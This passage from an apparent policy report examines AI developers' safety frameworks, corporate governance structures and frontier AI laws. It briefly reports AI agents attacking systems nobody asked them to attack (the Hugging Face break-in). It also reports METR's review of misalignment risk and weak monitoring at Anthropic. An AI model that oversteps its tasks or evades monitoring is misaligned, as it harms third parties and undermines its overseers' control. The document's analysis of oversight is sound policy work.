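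Smaller revisions had already relaxed other parts of the policy. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version extended the deadline to six months, which Anthropic justified by saying that the shorter one led to rushed tests. Anthropic also dropped a requirement for a fixed safety margin between the models it tested and the danger threshold, because nobody could measure the margin reliably. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring their security measures to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from ordinary users who got around the safeguards.

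Each of these changes had a technical justification, and Anthropic added new thresholds over the same period. But all three made the policy easier to comply with, and Anthropic itself decided whether the justifications were good enough.

The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include a strong argument, at each threshold, that the developer has contained the risk of catastrophe. Of these, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A firm promise to delay survives only in certain situations:

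| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has the lead |
| Every rival with a comparable model has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
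| Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Commercial pressure to continue is greatest in a close race with a careless rival, which is also where Anthropic has promised least.

The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. Under the July wording, AI that only keeps progress from slowing does not count. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define, and the company itself decides whether a model has reached it.

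### Reasons for the rewrite and the critics' reply

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change: test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, the US government had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, and no company could implement the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

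The policy itself also argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says it could have kept the old promise on paper by setting easy standards for future safeguards, but this would have defeated the purpose.

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when the company would rather continue, so a promise it can withdraw at that point does not constrain it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on Anthropic but describes its basic design principle as flexibility.

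Anthropic's case is strongest for safeguards that no company can build alone, since a promise to wait for them could mean stopping indefinitely. It is a weaker reason to drop the general promise, because in Gan's model even a company that slows down alone makes a catastrophe substantially less likely. Anthropic also withdrew the promise before it was tested, and acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which it stops and careless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

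In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and share the full text with at least 200 employees. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous too, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report. These duties make it easier for outsiders to judge Anthropic's decisions, but they do not set a level of risk at which it has to stop.

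### Exceptions for careless rivals

Anthropic's old promise to pause allowed for an exception. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, the company wrote that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would add little to the danger. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

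OpenAI has a similar clause. OpenAI states that if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

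OpenAI's clause is stricter because it applies only after a rival has acted, while Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards based on a forecast. But the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit if the rival has almost no safeguards. If adequate protection scores 10 on some scale and a careless rival scores 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet the requirement. Most of the restriction therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

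The argument behind both clauses also fits some dangers better than others. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, refusing the same request may prevent little harm. But if the danger is that a model acts against its developer's wishes, a second poorly controlled model can cause a disaster whatever the first one does.

In the repeated pledge game, a conditional promise can in principle support cooperation because each company keeps its pledge to avoid retaliation. This works only if retaliation hurts the company that broke its pledge. A developer that already ignores the risk of a catastrophe may not care if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards too.

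### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI's promise to stop development faced its first real test in August 2026. Under the company's framework, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

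On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It introduced stricter security controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but some training of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way.

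OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

The delays and the safeguards were both costly. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. The delays are evidence that a company will sometimes slow down without a legal order, but it is less clear that the framework caused them. The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part, and OpenAI might have paused after such an incident even without a written policy.

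It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise. Read plainly, the promise required the company to stop developing Astra until it had a Critical standard, but it stopped only part of the work. OpenAI could answer that the promise applied only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it introduced stricter controls on the day it announced the problem. Both readings are possible because the 2025 framework did not specify what a Critical standard would contain. OpenAI had to work that out when it already had the model and a commercial reason to release it.

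Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, a large improvement on the 59% refused by the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Here too, the framework set no required score, so an outsider cannot tell whether 91.5% was a pass. Refusal was only one of several layers of protection.

### Anthropic's voluntary steps in autumn 2026

Seven months after Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown that large groups of AI agents could attack systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that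 by 2026 researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators with employee-like access, without waiting for its rivals. Their job is to check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators had started work by late November.

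Anthropic took further steps on 30 November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, which briefly interrupts the cycle in which one model helps to build the next.

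Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's written policy did not require it, though the April revision confirmed that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic became more cautious in practice in the same year that it weakened its promise. Supporters of flexible policies can cite this as evidence that a company can act responsibly without a rigid rule. But a rival or regulator reading the policy in October could not have predicted the delay, and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

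The training delay probably has little effect on the whole field. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of six weeks. This is a forecast from a model, but a small number is plausible because Anthropic's other research and its rivals' training continue. The delay could matter more if Anthropic uses the time to fix serious problems in its own models, or if other companies follow.

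### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic concluded in a risk report that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR examined the evidence in October, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

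If a model is safe only because it lacks certain abilities, that reason no longer applies once a later model gains them, whereas a developer's ability to control its model may extend to a more capable successor. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Wang and colleagues could score companies only on public documents, and METR's finding suggests that such scores can be too generous even when a company publishes a great deal. The finding also shows the value of letting reviewers see unpublished material, but METR could do no more than publish its criticism. Nothing in Anthropic's policy obliges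 the company to stop if a reviewer disagrees.

### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's main argument for voluntary action is that good practice spreads. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

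The history of the frameworks partly supports the idea that Anthropic's framework influenced others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within eight months of Anthropic's, and some companies later added biological weapons filters similar to those in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish a framework. But Anthropic was not the only influence, since METR had proposed the idea and the Seoul commitments also called for frameworks. Companies also adopted similar exceptions. By May 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI had clauses that let them lower their safeguards in response to a rival.

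The practices that spread most clearly were ones that companies could adopt without giving up much. Anthropic reports that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but it dropped its general promise to pause, partly because other companies might not do the same. A long pause is also hard to reconcile with the "race to the top" strategy. Amodei acknowledges that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. A company that pauses long enough to lose its lead also loses some of the influence meant to make its example effective.

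The steps of autumn 2026 are a harder test because they require more of a company than publishing a document. By early December, rivals had had only a few days to respond to the training delay, so it is too soon to say whether any will match it. Amodei is not relying on them to do so, and has proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development.

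## Whether company structure can hold a company to its promises

A safety framework constrains a company only as much as the people who can rewrite it allow. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to use company structure to set in advance who those people are and what they must consider. Company structure here means the founding documents, share classes and boards that determine who can overrule whom.

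### Five ways to bind a company from within

| Device | Who holds the power | Who can sue | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | The directors | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board and a majority of shareholder votes |
| Controlling nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | The state attorney general, or the nonprofit's own directors | The nonprofit's board, under the attorney general's supervision |
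| Special shares | Whoever owns them | The owner, if the company ignores the shares' rights | Usually nobody without the owner's consent |
| Independent trust | The trustees | Whoever the trust agreement names | Whoever the trust agreement names |
| Board safety committee | The committee's members | Normally nobody outside the company | The full board |

A purpose clause goes in the company's charter, which Delaware law calls a certificate of incorporation. It changes what directors may consider but leaves the same directors in charge. The other devices give power to someone else. Special shares, for example, can carry the sole right to elect certain directors, however little their owner has invested. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can hold such shares to serve a stated purpose.

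The nearest the public has to a representative is the attorney general, and only if a nonprofit is involved.

### Why outsiders cannot enforce a public benefit duty

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must weigh profit, the company's stated purpose, and the interests of people the company materially affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

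Delaware law does not specify how much weight directors should give each interest. Suppose releasing a model now would earn $5 billion and slightly raise the risk of a disaster. The directors could defend either releasing it or waiting as a fair balance. A court will generally accept their decision if they were well informed, had no personal interest in it, and chose something a sensible person could have chosen.

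Only shareholders can sue over the duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, 2% was worth about $19 billion. Its stock market listing on 19 November lowered the threshold to $2 million, which made a suit much easier to bring but did not improve its chances of success. Shareholders also have more reason to complain about lost profits than about harm to people outside the company.

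The duty works better as legal protection for directors who want to be careful, and those who don't can ignore that protection. It protects Anthropic's board from lawsuits by angry investors when the board puts AI safety ahead of shareholder value, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's governance.

A company can also drop its public benefit status. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a majority of shareholder votes for this, down from two thirds. CNBC reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had given up similar status in Nevada in 2024.

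### OpenAI's nonprofit and its promise to a rival

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money. The nonprofit controlled that company, and investors' returns were capped, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first investors.

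In its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI makes an unusual promise to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI suggests that the promise might typically apply when the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This promise could make a race safer if rivals believed it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team cuts safety because a competitor is close behind, so it could be more careful if that competitor had promised to drop out. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough, careful enough and committed to the right values.

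The wording is also unclear when two companies are about equally close to AGI. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that he expected the company to have something he would call AGI by the end of that year. If so, Anthropic, whose models compete closely with OpenAI's, could plausibly be within two years of AGI too, but OpenAI could argue that Anthropic would not get there first. The charter remains on OpenAI's website, but the company has given little indication of how it would keep the promise.

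### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, and investors had no vote. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

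A board's right to dismiss a chief executive gives it little power if the company would lose its value when that person left. The threat of resignations that makes an AI company hard for a government to seize also makes it hard for its own board to discipline. OpenAI's employees also had a financial reason to want Sam Altman back, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

The episode's implications for safety are less clear, because a later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. More of the staff might have supported a board that had stopped a specific dangerous model and published its evidence.

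### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

In October 2024 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review of OpenAI's original plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

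OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, as Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported. The foundation kept control through Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

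The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General has 28 clauses. Delaware obtained matching terms on almost every point except the location of the headquarters. The table lists OpenAI's commitments and the campaigners' assessment of whether it had kept them.

| Clause | OpenAI's undertaking | Not For Private Gain's assessment, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep both headquarters in California, if this is consistent with the mission and directors' duties | Kept |
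| 2 | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | Kept |
| 3 | The company and the nonprofit have the same mission | Kept |
| 4 | The company publishes the OpenAI Charter | Kept |
| 5–6 | The nonprofit's directors serve its mission and charitable purpose | Presumed kept |
| 7 | The nonprofit must approve six kinds of change in writing, including a new mission, a sale of the company, or new shares that can elect directors | Presumed kept |
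| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | Potentially broken |
| 9 | The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's safety decisions | Presumed kept |
| 10 | The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend all of the company's board meetings | Presumed kept |
| 11 | The committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | Kept |
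| 12 | Continue to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Partly kept |
| 13 | The company gives the nonprofit the staff, services and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge | Potentially broken |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Not yet due, nobody named |
| 15 | Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially broken |
| 16 | Adopt conflict-of-interest policies and three committees made up of independent directors | Uncertain |
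| 17 | Publish a yearly report on progress towards the mission | Not yet due |
| 18 | Make the nonprofit's directors available to the attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | Presumed kept |
| 19 | Give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California | Presumed kept |
| 20 | Pay for experts whom the attorney general hires to review such changes | Not assessed |
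| 21 | Train directors who sit on both boards in their duties to each | Presumed kept |

The last seven clauses set out the legal terms. The attorney general's promise not to object depends on OpenAI's information being accurate. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement improves on OpenAI's earlier promises mainly because a public official can now take the company to court for breaking it. However, it sets no fixed penalty, and a citizen who thinks OpenAI has broken clause 8 can only ask an attorney general to act.

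Clauses 2 and 7 of the agreement would stop applying if the nonprofit gave up its Class N shares, which its board can decide to do. All but one of that board's members also sit on the company's board. Giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control, so the attorney general would get 21 days' notice but could not veto the decision.

Clause 8, the mission-only rule, covers everything the safety committee decides, but its scope is partly unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines which company decisions need the committee's approval. A model that OpenAI treated as a purely commercial matter might never reach the committee.

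The rule is useful because the nonprofit has its own interest in profit. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a decision to withhold a model that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost it nearly $20 billion. Campaigners have also asked OpenAI to confirm that the 5% stake it has proposed giving the US government would not come from the nonprofit's shares.

### How the safety committee has used its power

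When the attorneys general approved the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Evidence appeared in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback.

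This shows that the committee can slow a release, which an advisory body could not guarantee. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. If management hasn't resisted, it may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management found tolerable.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is less encouraging. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed hacking tests three days later. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone had told the committee about the earlier incidents. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November. The power to halt releases offers little protection against harm a model does during testing, unless the committee also learns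 what happens inside the company.

Overseeing the company takes staff. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the nonprofit has hired people to make grants but has no known employees who oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The two directors who joined both boards in July also run businesses that are significant customers of OpenAI.

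### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent, gave a special Class T share to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The share cannot earn money, but it lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust gained its seats gradually as time passed and Anthropic raised more money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

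The trust exerts influence by choosing the directors who oversee Anthropic's managers. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), it has no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the directors it chose could then try to stop them.

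The trust also helps protect Anthropic's public benefit status. The board normally has to approve a change to the certificate of incorporation before shareholders can vote on it, so directors elected by the trust could refuse to propose one.

Outsiders have found it hard to tell how secure the trust is. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reported that the trust's terms were still undisclosed days before Anthropic filed to sell shares. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the certificate in force at the time required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several share classes, to convert the Class T share into an ordinary one. But under the trust's original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard for an experimental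 arrangement, but investors could also use it to weaken the trust.

The listing added a second centre of power. The seven founders together control a Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which normally lets them choose the other three directors. If no majority of the founders agrees, their votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

One of the trust's four seats is also less secure than the rest. When the trust fills this seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require its members to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. The trust can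 therefore be sure of only three of the seven seats, the same number as the founders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Employees decided OpenAI's 2023 dispute by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its own employees a formal vote, which makes their influence more orderly. They may not use it to favour caution, though, because many hold shares whose value depends on growth.

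The trust has not always used its power. A director it had elected resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trust was also a member short after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to avoid a fight with it, though there is no sign that Cuéllar acted improperly.

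The four remaining trustees had backgrounds in global health, national security, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It may be well placed to notice a conflict of interest or a reckless executive, but less able to judge whether a risk report is missing something.

### Google and Meta

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have no public benefit duty, controlling nonprofit or mission trust, but they do have special shares that give their founders a majority of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's arrangement with Zuckerberg's at Meta. The other shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg whether he wanted to delay a model for safety's sake or rush it out, and no trustee or nonprofit could replace his board.

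Directors of a conventional company can spend money on safety if they think it will protect the company in the long run, but they have less legal room to sacrifice profits to protect people outside the company. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a suit by a Meta shareholder who argued that directors should consider the harm Meta did to the rest of the economy, and so to shareholders' other investments. The court held that directors owe their duty to shareholders as owners of that particular company.

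The difference in structure has not produced an obvious difference in documented conduct. In Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments, Google and Microsoft, both conventional companies, scored only slightly below OpenAI and Anthropic. However, those scores are weak evidence of how a company would behave if safety became very expensive.

### Whether these structures survive investor pressure

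OpenAI's structure survived in a weaker form. Investors and staff reversed the board's firing of Sam Altman within four days, and two years later the company removed its cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept control of the business largely because two attorneys general intervened. They could do so only because OpenAI had started as a charity, so its original structure did help. Anthropic was never a charity, and no equivalent official oversees its mission.

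Anthropic's structure has been tested for less time. The company announced its training delay and release pause eleven days after its shares began trading, and public shareholders could not have prevented either. But the decision shows what the founders were willing to do while they held most of the votes, and the trust may have had no part in it. If the founders had wanted to speed up, their voting control would also have protected them from cautious investors.

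A board that is free to ignore shareholders still has to pay suppliers, and a long pause would make that harder. As part of its restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, though revenue had grown 45% in three months.

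Two companies are too few to show how well such structures work in general. Founders who worry about AI safety are more likely to adopt them, so any caution may come from the founders rather than the structure. The chemical companies that joined Responsible Care likewise differed from those that stayed out. A better test would be a dispute in which a committee or trust blocked a profitable model against management's wishes and its members kept their positions. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and its agreement with California does not specify whether the safety committee's contractual rights must remain in force after the sale.

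## Frontier AI laws and how they are enforced

A statute can cover every frontier developer, whereas OpenAI's agreement with California binds only OpenAI and Anthropic's trust oversees only Anthropic. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. All three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act is much broader but includes duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

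### Who must do what

The New York column describes the RAISE Act after amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 computing operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models above 10^25 operations on the EU market |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A summary of training data, plus safety summaries in some cases under the Code of Practice |
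| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff, and an anonymous channel | No special protection | General EU whistleblower law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
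| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for fines |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in a company's share price. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

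When a large developer releases a new frontier model, California's SB 53 requires it to summarise its assessments of these risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. The law's text appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

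Developers give some of the most useful information to the government but not to the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Officials therefore learn something about unreleased models, but only what the company has assessed and chosen to summarise.

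The whistleblower protection is strong but covers few people. It applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of these employees shows that reporting a danger contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, update them every month, and pass their reports to directors every quarter. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

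The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, neither of which lets them stop a release. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documents, inform businesses that build on the model, and have a copyright policy. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a "systemic risk". Their providers must also test and secure them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

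### Promises that companies write for themselves

SB 53 combines law and self-regulation. The company writes its own framework, and the state can fine the company for failing to publish or follow it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law lets companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the technical expertise, and it requires disclosure so that officials can check the results and learn what later laws should require.

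Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue a developer simply for ignoring its own framework, which nobody could do before 2026. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whatever the framework contains, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose one company's framework promises that independent testers will have the final version of every model for eight weeks, while another's promises to consult third parties "where appropriate". Both address the topic SB 53 requires, but the first company could be fined for falling a week short, while the second company's promise is too vague to enforce easily.

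Events since January 2026 are consistent with this worry but do not prove it. OpenAI keeps some of its stronger practices outside its document on legal compliance, and a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, though it gave other reasons. A fair test would compare how precise frameworks were before and after the law, both in companies it covers and in companies it does not.

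Raising the fine could make companies' promises vaguer. A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, so it probably does little to discourage precise promises. A $1 billion fine would discourage them a great deal, unless the law also set a minimum that every framework had to meet. California may move toward such a minimum. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards. These recommendations would need legislation.

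### What signing the European Code changes

The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and a Code of Practice turns them into specific steps. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security requires a signatory to give the AI Office its framework and a report on each model's risks, including which risks it considers acceptable and why. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

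Companies must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act. The Commission has said that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. It can still fine them, but has said that it may take their commitments into account when it sets the amount.

A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The Commission expects the company to explain how its measures compare with the Code and has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. In summer 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

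A company that withdraws from the Code still has to satisfy the AI Act, whereas one that withdraws from the White House accord has no remaining duty under it. The Act also avoids a difficulty in the model by Han and colleagues, where a team that refuses to sign is free to work unsafely. A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act and has more paperwork to complete.

### Whether the fines exceed the gain from a breach

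In the pledge game, a penalty deters a breach when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what the company gains from the breach. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could make an extra $100 million by skipping tests that its framework promises and releasing a model a month early.

| Law | Largest fine | What it would take to outweigh a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
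| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | More than 100 violations, even if detection is certain |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | At least 35 violations, even if detection is certain |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | A chance of detection above one in six |

SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so skipping a set of tests might be one violation or several, though it is hard to imagine more than a hundred. Late amendments sharply cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Even $10 million would not have been enough here unless a court found more than ten violations.

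The maximum European fine is high enough in principle to deter a breach, but the Commission can impose less. A fine of a tenth of the maximum, $60 million, would leave the developer $40 million better off even if the Commission always caught it. The power to withdraw a model from the market may be a stronger deterrent, because it can end the profits that made the breach worthwhile.

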